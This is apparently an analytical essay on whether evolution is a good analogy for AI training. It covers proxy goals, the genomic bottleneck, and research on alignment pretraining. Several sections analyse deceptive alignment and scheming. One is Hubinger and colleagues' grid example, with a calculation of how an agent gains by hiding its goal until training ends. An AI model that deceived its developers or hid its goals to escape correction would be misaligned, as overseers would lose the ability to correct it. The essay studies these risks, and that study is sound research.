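GRPO generates several responses to the same prompt and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Training then makes every word in a response more or less likely according to that one score. Backpropagation calculates how each parameter affected the probability of each word, but it doesn't identify which words earned the reward. If a model takes a pointless detour and still solves the problem, training reinforces the detour along with the solution. Training can separate the two only by using many other attempts, some with detours and some without.

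Selection separates good genes from bad ones in much the same way. GRPO scores a response with the same formula that evolution strategies use to score an altered model (Z_i). Qiu and colleagues argue that gradient estimates in reinforcement learning get noisier as responses get longer, and that assigning credit to individual words is difficult and may not help.

In reinforcement learning, gradient descent still corrects every parameter separately, but the corrections follow a noisy estimate of what worked. The concern in the risk papers is greatest for AIs trained on long tasks. Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of scheming, for example, assumed training on long and varied real-world tasks. Gradient descent is least precise in this kind of training, which weakens objections that rely on its precision.

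### Goals that earn the same score

Even with perfect credit assignment, gradient descent can only correct errors that the loss measures. As with the red doors, networks with different goals can produce the same outputs in training and so have the same loss. If those outputs achieve the lowest possible loss, the slope is zero for every parameter whichever goal the network has, so gradient descent leaves the parameters unchanged.

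Hubinger and colleagues describe several cleaning robots that would pass the same training for different reasons. One wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, and another wants dust in its vacuum cleaner. Both clean floors while that is the easiest way to get what they want. Later, the first may scatter the dust to sweep it up again, and the second may vacuum the soil out of a potted plant.

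In a stranger example, a robot wants to reduce the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it collects is destroyed. This mistake makes it clean well, and it would stop cleaning if it learned the truth, so training would tend to preserve the mistake. Precise credit assignment does not help here and might even hurt, since gradient descent would counteract any change that corrected the belief and lowered the score.

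Precision does help when a wrong goal raises the training loss. Luck strongly affects which animals survive, so selection may never remove a trait that reduces fitness only slightly. Gradient descent can respond to small differences in the loss if they are consistent across batches. Some human quirks may have persisted only because selection was too noisy to remove them, and that kind of mistake should be less common in AI training. But selection strongly favoured the desires for food and sex in the evolution argument because they served fitness among our ancestors, and a more precise method in the same environment would have favoured them too.

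Hubinger and colleagues suggest a way to train an AI's goal directly, by giving the AI a separate component that predicts the reward and a built-in procedure that searches for actions with a high predicted reward. Training would then correct a wrong prediction even if it happened to lead to a good action. This removes part of the problem, but the predictions could still go wrong in many ways outside the situations covered in training.

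### Different methods with the same reward

When several networks would achieve the same loss, the training method can influence which one training produces. The work on evolution strategies provides some evidence of this, because it applies two training methods to the same model and reward.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a four-billion-parameter model separately on each of four tasks. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

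| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 steps | Evolution strategies, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

They then trained the model on all four tasks in turn, with 100 steps per task for evolution strategies. The two methods again had broadly similar scores on the tasks, but evolution strategies moved the parameters about 90 to 110 times as far as GRPO, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's. GRPO left about 88% of the parameters almost unchanged, compared with 2% to 4% for evolution strategies.

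The models also differed on tests they hadn't been trained for. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, it rose by 2.2 percentage points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

Hoy and colleagues attribute the large movement to a random walk. Under evolution strategies, parameters that do not affect the reward keep drifting because every update changes them randomly. Idealised gradient descent leaves these parameters unchanged. The paper mentions that other researchers have found similar random walks in the evolution of an influenza virus. Separate correction therefore has the advantage of causing fewer accidental changes. But the tests measured knowledge and skill, so they do not show whether either method is more likely to produce the intended goal.

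An experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests the opposite. They rewarded a model only for matching the length of a short correct answer. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, which scored as well as real answers of the same length. Evolution strategies earned comparable rewards without any such penalty, and the researchers saw no nonsense. They suggest that evolution strategies favour solutions that still work after small random changes to the parameters, and that solutions that exploit the reward in this way rarely do.

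The evidence is thin because the experiment used a simple task with four runs per setting, and the researchers were promoting the method. The reward was also faulty, so the experiment doesn't show a model learning the wrong goal from a good reward. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more precise method is safer, since precision may also help training find loopholes.

### Why proxies may come first

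The slope for each parameter is calculated as if all the other parameters stayed fixed. This is harmless for a small step, but it affects the order in which a network acquires its abilities. If a and b both start at zero in the two-parameter network above, the output is zero for every input. Raising both parameters would bring the output closer to 1, but raising either alone would leave it at zero, so both slopes are zero and neither parameter changes. If a were 3 instead, the slope for b would be large and b would start to grow immediately.

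Hubinger and colleagues suggest that, for a similar reason, training will build the machinery for pursuing proxies first. They call a piece of a network's computation a subprocess, and point out that some subprocesses are useful only once others exist. A system that pursues proxies needs a subprocess that predicts how its actions affect the proxies, which in humans would be knowing how to get food. A system that pursues the training objective through those proxies also needs one that predicts how the proxies affect the objective, which in humans would be knowing how food affects the number of one's descendants. The second subprocess is useless to an animal that doesn't know how to find food.

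An inner optimizer would therefore reliably pursue the training objective only later, if at all. This argument starts from the fact that gradient descent corrects each parameter separately, so conceding that fact does not weaken the argument.

The argument is also informal, as its proponents say, and it assumes that the computation divides neatly into these parts. That may poorly describe a language model that learned a great deal about both proxies and objectives before anyone trained it to act. The argument concerns only the order in which the parts develop, not the final result. Training rewards adding the second subprocess if the proxies sometimes fail, but it may stop with the proxies in place if they always work.

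### CoinRun

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues, who also trained the agent that hoarded keys, tested what happens when a proxy always works during training. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The game generates new levels automatically, but in training the coin was always at the far right end. An agent that pursued the coin and an agent that ran to the end would have earned the same reward.

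The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Gradient descent had corrected every parameter throughout training, but that did not prevent this, because the coin was at the end of every training level.

The researchers also trained agents on sets of levels where a small share of the levels had the coin in a random place. The larger this share, the less often the agents ran past the coin. Agents that ran to the end now sometimes missed the reward, and gradient descent could use that difference in reward.

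The critic's hope is therefore justified where training includes situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. CoinRun's designers could easily create such situations because they knew which two goals to separate and could put the coin wherever they liked. Developers of a general-purpose AI would have to guess which proxies it might have learned. They would also have to deal with goals that lead to different behaviour only once the AI has options it lacked in training, as humans' ancestors lacked contraception.

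## Evolution had to work through a small genome

Natural selection changes how common genes are. Genes influence behaviour by guiding the growth of a brain, which then learns from experience. A genome holds far less information than the brain it helps to build, a mismatch that neuroscientists call the genomic bottleneck. Gradient descent does not have this bottleneck because it sets the parameters of the finished network directly.

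Risk papers concede this difference but draw different conclusions from it. One conclusion is that the genome bottleneck may have helped make humans inner optimizers, which is mildly reassuring about AI because AI training lacks the bottleneck. Another is that the bottleneck helped make humans kind, which is worrying for the same reason.

### What a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemicals and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. The genome has to cover the whole body as well as the brain, and much of it is repetitive.

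The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, estimates how much information it would take to list every connection in the brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, for a total of at least 10¹⁴. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so listing where every connection leads would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Zador concludes that the genome is at least six orders of magnitude too small to hold this list, though his figures give a factor of about 600,000 rather than a million.

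A genome can be large enough to specify every connection in a small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that a table of every possible connection between them would take about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

In larger animals, genes have to specify rules for wiring the brain. A rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours would produce a grid of any size, and other rules match neurons by the molecules on their surfaces. These rules can still produce very specific behaviour. Zador notes that different species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and complexity, and that mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

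Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and gradient descent can set every one of them. At 2 bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the human genome. A list of the connections in a human brain would take up even more, about 460 terabytes, but natural selection can set only the 750-megabyte genome from which the brain grows.

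Storage space is a rough measure, since a network may not use all of its capacity. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare how fast the two processes learn. They say selection among human ancestors could add only a few bits to the genome per generation, and that gradient descent learns more from a thousand batches of text than selection adds to the genome in a thousand generations.

The bottleneck applies only to what people inherit. Zador describes animals as the product of two nested loops, an outer loop of evolution and an inner loop of learning within a lifetime. Learning can change neural connections directly. He thinks training a network serves as both loops. On this view, the genome had to contain drives and ways of learning from which a person's wants would usually develop, rather than all of the wants themselves.

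### Growing a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short description can specify a network that works before it has learned anything. They used a large network to perform a task and a much smaller one as its genome. The small network takes code numbers for any two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair fills in all the connections.

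The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. They put the small network's approximation into the large network and repeated the cycle. They describe the aim as minimising

J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where G is the artificial genome, E₀(G) is the large network's error before it learns anything itself, H(G) is the complexity of the genome, and γ sets how much complexity matters. In practice, they fixed the size of the small network and reduced the error as far as they could.

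The large network for recognising handwritten digits had about 600,000 parameters and reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A genome 322 times smaller than the network gave it 94% accuracy with no further training, compared with 10% for random connections. Even a genome 1,038 times smaller gave 79%. On the harder task of sorting colour photographs into ten categories, such as cats and airplanes, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

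The researchers had also hoped that a tight limit would preserve general features and discard details of the particular task, but the results were mixed. Compressed connections for recognising digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothing. When the researchers moved from photographs to pictures of house numbers, the first two layers worked better if they came through the small network than if they were copied directly, but the last two layers did worse than random ones.

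These experiments make it plausible that a genome could specify a capable brain through compact rules. They are weaker evidence about what kind of brain such rules would favour. A network that labels images has little use for searching among possible actions. The researchers applied the method to Atari video games such as Space Invaders too, but playing a game well does not show that a network searches. The researchers also trained both networks by gradient descent, because it was more efficient than imitating evolution.

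### Compression and inner optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system that searches for good actions is often a compressed version of one that stores them. Suppose training requires a system to get through one very long maze. The system could store every turn, or it could store a general method for finding a path, which takes up no more space if the maze gets longer. A training process that strongly favours short descriptions might produce a system that uses the general method. That system could then solve other mazes, despite training on only one.

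Chess is similar, because it has a vast number of positions but a player can handle all of them by looking ahead using some rules of thumb. But compression does not always favour search, because some tasks, such as memorising random labels, have no general method to find.

The paper briefly applies this reasoning to evolution, describing what it calls an "information funnel". Evolution shapes the brain only through DNA, which creates pressure to compress the brain's structure. That pressure might favour inner optimizers, but deep learning has no such funnel.

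The concession weakens the evolution argument at an early step. If humans pursue goals largely because their brains had to grow from a small genome, then the human case is weaker evidence that trained networks will pursue goals at all. But the same paper also argues that inner optimizers can arise because varied environments reward systems that can work out what to do on the spot. Human ancestors faced both pressures, and there is no obvious way to tell how much each contributed. Trained networks don't have to grow from a small genome, but developers train them on a wide range of tasks, so the second pressure remains.

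Machine learning could also come to have a bottleneck like the genome. Hubinger and colleagues note that developers might train one system to design networks for many problems. That system would need a single policy for all of them, so it would have to compress information about network design, much as a genome compresses the plan for a brain.

Time limits, by contrast, favor stored answers, because searching takes longer. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four successive operations in each, so it can perform only about 500 steps in a row before producing the next piece of text. Their "wild guess" is that the model is mostly an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structures. One would expect roughly this from a training process with plenty of storage and little time.

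They are describing models from 2024, and they note that later reasoning models can carry out much longer computations by writing down intermediate steps and building on them. Hubinger and colleagues had listed the ability to save and recall information as something that makes inner optimizers more likely, because it loosens the limit on time. The lack of a genome-like bottleneck is therefore less reassuring for a model that reasons at length than for one that answers immediately.

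### How much simplicity bias gradient descent keeps

Gradient descent also favours simple solutions to some extent. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost every training method to do so. A network has a limited number of parameters, so training has to get as much performance as it can from them. Developers may also penalise large parameter values or make different parts of a network share parameters. Even without these measures, networks are more likely to fit a simple function to their training data than a complicated one.

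Carlsmith is especially convinced by the explanation that training favors simpler algorithms because they free up parameters that the network can use to earn more reward. He also mentions evidence that a network with random parameters is more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one, which would mean the bias toward simplicity exists before training begins, but he says he hasn't looked into it in depth.

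The size of the bias matters more than its existence, and for goals it may be very small. Carlsmith assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

A million parameters at 2 bytes each take up 2 megabytes. That is about 1/400,000 of the storage of Llama 3.1 405B but 1/375 of the human genome. A genome would not store a concept in this form, but the comparison gives some idea of how much larger a share of storage a complicated goal might take up in a genome shaped by evolution than in a model trained by gradient descent.

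Making honesty a goal could take even less of a network's capacity, because a capable model needs a concept of honesty anyway to understand people. Training would only have to connect that concept to whatever drives the model's behaviour. If the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit code could pick out any one of them. Carlsmith allows one parameter per bit, which gives 50 parameters out of a trillion. He expects the details to be tricky, and real networks may not work like a database with numbered entries, but the estimate would have to be too low by an enormous factor for the number of parameters to matter much.

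Carlsmith also doubts that assuming a strong preference for simple goals leads to sensible predictions. If the simplest long-term goal were to maximise the amount of hydrogen, a strong enough bias towards simplicity would give that goal to an AI trained only to collect gold coins. He points out that human goals have an intelligible connection to reproduction and do not look like the simplest goals. If so, evolution did not select goals for simplicity alone, even though it faced a much tighter size limit than gradient descent does.

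This undermines one of the 2019 paper's reasons for expecting proxy goals, which was that proxies tend to be simpler to specify than the training objective. Simplicity may matter far less when a goal has to fit into a trillion parameters than it did when a goal had to fit into a genome. The paper's other arguments are unaffected, because a process that selects only on the training score still can't distinguish between two goals that earn the same score.

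### Selecting whole brains

Carlsmith describes a thought experiment in which natural selection continues for a very long time while human technology stays frozen. To make it more like machine learning, he suggests imagining that evolution selects entire human brains directly, including their concepts, rather than genomes that build brains. He adds that it would be better still to imagine that evolution had selected brains this way from the beginning. Humans might then have had quite different values by the time they discovered evolution.

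Genes cannot easily act on what a person learns. Someone's idea of a great-grandchild, for example, depends on connections that formed through experience and differ from one brain to the next. A gene that made people care more about great-grandchildren would have to work through something that develops reliably in everyone, such as a response to a baby's face. If children instead inherited their parents' adult brains with small random changes, a change that strengthened the motivation attached to the idea of a great-grandchild could spread directly.

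Under these assumptions, Carlsmith finds it "easier to imagine" that humans would have come to value something quite close to genetic fitness. If he is right, people's lack of interest in genetic fitness may be due more to evolution working through genomes than to selection by a score, which would make it weaker evidence about AI.

But the thought experiment both removes the genome and gives brains a concept of genetic fitness, which ancestral humans lacked, so the imagined improvement could come from either change. Carlsmith's claim is also only about what is easier to imagine.

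Direct selection would not guarantee a good result either, because other goals might be just as easy to reach. Carlsmith compares this to a man who lives within ten miles of ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones. Any particular Mexican restaurant might be as close as any particular Chinese one, but the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese. Similarly, if far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, the nearest goal that earns full reward may lead to scheming.

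A forum post, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same difference. It points out that the dog genome contains no code for the concept of what humans would want from an ideal companion, and argues that gradient descent is vastly better at instilling such complex concepts. Language models do seem to have them, but this removes only one obstacle, because a model can have a concept of what people want without being motivated by it.

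### Did the bottleneck make people kind?

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gradient descent can store far more information in a model than evolution could in a genome, and they consider this bad news. They explain human honesty much as they explain friendship. A genome could not hold a complete guide to lying, and human ancestors had to appear honest in many situations before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. Natural selection therefore sometimes produced people who cared about honesty for its own sake. A model can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so gradient descent could produce an AI that is honest only when honesty benefits it.

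Evolutionary biology supports the part of this account that says cooperation was useful. Biologists explain cooperation partly by kin selection, in which genes spread when their carriers help relatives who share them, and partly by reciprocity, in which helpers are helped in return by those they helped or by others who know their reputation. These theories show why being helpful and trustworthy can be advantageous, but they apply to genomes of any size and do not establish whether the helper cares about others or merely calculates.

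The claim about kindness also requires that real friendship and honesty took less genetic information than a convincing imitation would have. Yudkowsky and Soares make this sound plausible, but they cite no measurement or comparison that would test it.

A small genome cannot be enough to make a species kind. Zador notes that the human genome is about average in size for a mammal, so lions, which kill cubs, face much the same bottleneck. At most, a small genome might favour real kindness over pretence in a species whose social life already rewards appearing kind. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since they also stress the particular circumstances of human ancestors.

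If genes can specify the length and layout of a deer mouse's burrow, they might also be able to specify some rules about when to deceive. People lie and betray their friends more readily in some circumstances than others, so human honesty is already partly conditional. A genome may be too small to hold a complete guide to lying, but a rough guide would not obviously take more space than a sincere attachment to honesty.

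Genome size is not fixed. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as the human one, and Zador suggests that the human genome's limited capacity may be an advantage that evolution has kept. The limit on how many bits selection can add in each generation might explain better than total storage why evolution relied on simple solutions. This would preserve most of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but the bottleneck would be the speed of selection more than the size of the genome.

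*Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, gives a different account of kindness that depends much less on genome size. It suggests that human ancestors needed to predict one another to tell friends from enemies. Since their brains were alike, each could use their own brain to model someone else's. This modeling was not perfectly separate from their own feelings, which is why people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their toe. An AI starts without a humanlike brain and has to learn about people from scratch, so it can't use this shortcut in the same way.

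They present this as a guess and expect the true history to be more complicated. They also think culture mattered, including the role of Christian universalism in ending slavery. *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, includes the view that love, honour and altruism reflect the particular conditions in which hunter-gatherers lived. If these accounts are right, AI training lacks several possible causes of human kindness, and the pessimistic conclusion does not depend on the claim about genomes. But the accounts are no better established than that claim.

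The philosopher Maarten Boudry draws nearly the opposite lesson from the difference between evolution and AI training. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) describes natural selection as a brutally competitive process that tends to produce selfish creatures, so he considers it crucial to ask whether a superintelligent machine evolved this way before deciding whether to fear it. He emphasises different products of natural selection than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but it produced both friendship and the killing of cubs. An AI that did not evolve this way lacks one cause of kindness and one cause of cruelty, so the difference does not show whether it would be kinder or crueller than an evolved creature.

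AI training may also favor honesty for reasons that do not depend on a genome. Deception takes extra thought, which could count against it in training. Carlsmith observes that a murderer has to invent a story about the night of the murder and keep it consistent, while an innocent person can just remember what they were doing. He imagines a network that performs 10,000 sequential steps and uses ten of them to decide to behave well for strategic reasons. That would take up 0.1% of its computation, whereas having a simpler goal than honesty would save at most 0.0001% of its parameters. He calls the calculation hazy and thinks both effects could be too small to matter. The extra computation would also matter less to an AI that was much more capable than the people checking it.

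### Whether both uses of the bottleneck can be right

The two uses of the concession are compatible. A network that never had to grow from a genome could be less likely to become an inner optimizer, and less likely to be kind if it did become one. But the first effect reduces the danger from the second, because an AI's goals matter less if it can't pursue them capably. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need another reason to expect capable goal pursuit. They can point to the difficult and varied tasks on which developers train AI, since planning helps with such tasks regardless of how much storage a network has.

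The harder question is how strongly gradient descent favours simplicity, because either answer supports one pessimistic argument and weakens another. A strong bias would support the expectation of simple proxy goals, but it would also favour real honesty over an elaborate pretence, if real honesty is as simple as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. A weak bias would allow the pretence, but it would also allow an AI to learn the complicated goals its developers intend. Carlsmith's estimates suggest that the bias is weak for goals. If so, the size of the human genome does little to predict whether an AI will be honest, and more depends on which behaviour training rewards and what the AI already understands when training shapes its goals.

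## Humans could not know what they were selected for

Someone who wanted above all to spread their genes would need some idea of what genes are, and for nearly all of human history nobody had one. Hubinger and colleagues concede that evolution seems to differ from machine learning here. Early humans could not infer from anything they saw or felt that DNA existed, or how their actions affected their genetic fitness. A language model, by contrast, learns from text about honesty, helpfulness and the training of language models before its developers start training it to be honest and helpful.

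### The cost of an inborn goal

If humans could not learn the concept of genetic fitness from experience, the genome would have had to encode it. According to Hubinger and colleagues, humans who pursued fitness directly would have needed an innate model of DNA and of the many things that influence fitness. That model would have lengthened the brain's specification, and the genome had little spare capacity. A desire for food or an aversion to pain takes much less information to specify because it relates directly to signals the senses already provide.

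An innate model would also have taken a lot of computation to use. A child born with one would know what to aim for but not what to do, and would have to infer how a stubbed toe, a meal or a favour to a friend affected its chances of reproducing many years later. Mistakes in these inferences would reduce the child's fitness. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that early humans may not have had nearly enough computing power to manage without shortcuts such as pain.

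Carlsmith similarly thinks it is much harder to evolve a mind that represents "passing on my genes" and adopts this as its goal than one that cares about injury, sex and power. But he adds in parentheses that "starting with cognitively sophisticated agents might help", a point he believes he heard Hubinger make on a podcast. He doesn't develop this, although it matters a great deal for AI because developers now start with a model that already has sophisticated concepts.

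Ignorance of genes only partly explains why humans don't aim to maximize their genetic fitness. Our ancestors could see who their children and grandchildren were, so a desire for as many surviving descendants as possible would have served fitness well without any knowledge of DNA. Yet few people put that desire above everything else. The rest of the explanation might be that working out how each action affects one's descendants takes a lot of effort, or that genes can't easily act on a concept that each brain learns for itself.

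People now know about genes, but as Soares observed, they have not started eating and having sex for the sake of genetic fitness. This is good evidence that learning what one was selected for does not by itself change what one wants. But people learned about genes long after evolution had shaped their desires, and selection has had only a few generations to act on anyone who has the concept. A language model learns the concept first and then goes through many corrections, so human history doesn't show what selection does in that order.

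### What a language model already knows

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, which uses far less data, developers train it to follow instructions and behave as they want.

Ngo and colleagues asked a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 about itself, including its architecture and training, and it answered 85% of the questions correctly. Earlier tests by other researchers had been inconclusive. GPT-4 also identified every news article in a test set that was too recent to have been in its pretraining data. Without explicit dates, it could still use clues such as a person's change of job. Ngo and colleagues expect future models to use this kind of knowledge without prompting, because knowing what supervisors want helps a model earn reward.

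Both obstacles that humans faced are smaller for a model that already has a concept of honesty. Training can build on that concept, and the model can often tell whether a sentence it is about to write would be honest, whereas the effect of a stubbed toe on reproduction is decades away. It is harder for the model to judge what serves an objective such as a user's long-term welfare, because those consequences are also distant and hard to predict.

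### Understanding an objective without pursuing it

Risk papers reply that a system can understand an objective without caring about it. Carlsmith expects that becoming more capable will require AI systems to understand what people want, whether or not they share those aims. The difficulty is getting them to pursue those aims as ends in themselves.

He gives an example, based on a point by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which developers train sophisticated agents to get bananas in a complex environment where success depends on understanding people. The agents might learn what people mean by good behaviour better than people do, and might behave well whenever someone gave them bananas for it, but they could still care only about bananas.

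Ngo and colleagues argue that a highly capable model may realise what its developers really wanted without adopting that as its goal, because the model does not choose its own goals. Gradient descent selects them for low training error, and its other tendencies, such as a bias towards simple solutions, also shape them. Greater understanding can even make matters worse if the training signal is wrong. When researchers put examples with false labels in a prompt, smaller language models commonly ignored the labels, while larger ones picked up the pattern and produced more falsehoods.

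This is a good answer to the claim that understanding guarantees good goals, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that training can instil a goal more easily when the model already has the concept. Carlsmith himself allows that the best-performing agents, especially once they can understand the criteria for success, may be those that care about the criteria for their own sake. An agent that behaves well only to get bananas has to keep checking whether good behaviour will get it any, though neither side has shown how much of a disadvantage this is.

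### When knowledge makes deception possible

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a training objective can become part of a system. Training may adjust the system's goal until it matches the objective, which they call internalisation. Or the system may learn about the objective from its input while keeping a different goal. Humans learned about evolution in the second way. The paper's AI example is a system that forecasts technology share prices. Its developers might give it data about current AI to improve its forecasts, and it could use the same data to work out how they were training it.

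A system that knows what it is being selected for can learn the intended goal more easily. But a system with the wrong goal could use the same knowledge to hide that goal, which makes deceptive alignment possible. Early humans could not have done this, since they did not know natural selection was happening.

The 2019 paper's grid example shows why a system might deceive its developers. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's goal is to reach corner B, and developers can change that goal only after the first two of its five runs. The table compares the agent's options.

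| Strategy | Run 1 (training) | Run 2 (training) | Runs 3–5 | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B | A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Go to B in the second run | A | B | A, A, A | 1 |
| Wait until training ends | A | A | B, B, B | 3 |

Waiting wins because three runs follow training. If there were only one, waiting would gain the agent nothing.

The advantage also depends on the agent knowing which run it is in. Suppose it cannot tell, and goes to B with probability p each time. Its expected number of visits to B is then

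p + (1 − p)p + 3(1 − p)²p.

The first two terms cover the training runs, in which a visit to B ends all later visits. The last term covers the three runs after training, which the agent reaches with its goal intact only if it went to A twice. The expression is highest at p = 5/9, or about 0.56, though Hubinger and colleagues give the best value as about 0.61. Either probability yields about 1.13 expected visits to B, barely more than the one visit the agent gets by going to B immediately. In this example, nearly all the benefit of deception comes from being able to tell when training has ended.

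The example also assumes that a single mistake in training replaces the agent's whole goal. Gradient descent makes only a small change after each mistake, so an agent that went to B early might keep much of its original goal. It would then lose less by disobeying early and have less reason to wait.

### What deception requires besides knowledge

Hubinger and colleagues propose that a system can be deceptively aligned only if it knows that training selects it for a particular objective, has a goal that extends across parameter updates, and expects the threat of modification to end.

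Current language models plausibly have much of the necessary knowledge. A system would need only some idea of what training was selecting for, not a detailed theory of gradient descent. The paper suggests that developers might want to limit a system's access to this information, but questions how far they could, because many advanced systems will have to work in places where it is easy to find.

Knowledge alone gives a system no reason to deceive. If the agent in the grid cared only about reaching B in the current run, it would go there at once, and its developers would see the mistake and correct it. The paper says it is unclear when training would encourage goals that extend across updates. The most plausible case is when good performance requires such goals, for example because actions in one training episode permanently affect later ones.

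Ngo and colleagues give further reasons to expect long-term goals. Developers may train AI directly on long tasks, such as scientific research or running an organisation. A goal without a time limit may also be simpler to represent, since "follow instructions" is shorter than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". This helps explain why a goal might last, but it applies to good goals as much as bad ones, so it doesn't explain why the goal would be wrong.

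A system's expectation that the threat of modification will end does not have to be correct. The system might infer that training will stop, or think it could escape, and either belief could lead it to wait. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a system would discover this by trial and error, so it would need abstract reasoning or a prior belief that the threat might end. Modern models may have read that developers train a model and then release it, so they could meet this requirement more easily than the systems of 2019.

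If a system meets all these requirements, the outcome depends partly on whether training corrects its goal before it understands the objective well enough to behave perfectly. If the system understands the objective first, it stops making mistakes that reveal its goal, and further training does little to change that goal. A pretrained language model starts closer to that point because it already understands much of what its developers want.

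But the 2019 analysis assumes a system that has its own goal before it learns about the training objective. Language models may reverse this order. They learn what honesty and helpfulness are during pretraining, when it is far from clear that they have any lasting goals. Fine-tuning might then make the intended goal their first lasting one, leaving them no earlier goal to protect.

The reply therefore doesn't restore the original inference from humans to AI. If humans failed to adopt fitness as a goal partly because they could not conceive of it, their failure is weaker evidence about systems that can conceive of their training objective. The reply is a different argument, that a system could use its understanding to protect a wrong goal it already had. That leaves open where the wrong goal came from and why it would last. The 2019 paper's point that many goals earn the same score in training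 can answer the first question, even for a system that knows exactly what its developers want. The paper offers less on the second, and Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis of whether training leads to deception speculative.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Researchers have recently begun to test how much a model's earlier training text affects its later behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, and with it about 9% of the original pretraining data. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations.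 The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often, in per cent, the models chose the bad action before fine-tuning.

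| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more, even in scenarios the documents did not cover. This is mildly encouraging for developers who cannot prevent models from learning about their own situation.

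The researchers then fine-tuned all four models in the same way. On the covered scenarios, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model previously trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to target.

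These results show that pretraining text can affect which action a model picks, but they are weak evidence of what goals it would pursue. A model could answer correctly because it had learned what AI assistants usually do in stories. The models were also too weak for realistic tests with tools and long tasks, and the fine-tuning did not include the reinforcement learning on reasoning problems that is now common. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that starts fine-tuning with good tendencies could be less likely to acquire a wrong goal early and then protect it. They did not test this, and they note that researchers know little about how language models form goals.

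### A model that endorsed a rule and broke it

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) instead added the documents after pretraining, in a stage called midtraining. The documents discussed a specification of how the models should behave. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. The documents resolved an ambiguity in the fine-tuning examples, much as if someone had told the maze agent in advance that doors mattered rather than redness.

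Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later training can undo this effect. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter of rules loosely based on fairness, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, and another on the same amount about clerks who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew.

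In tests where the two motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The text each model had been given determined which of the two equally successful motives guided its choices.

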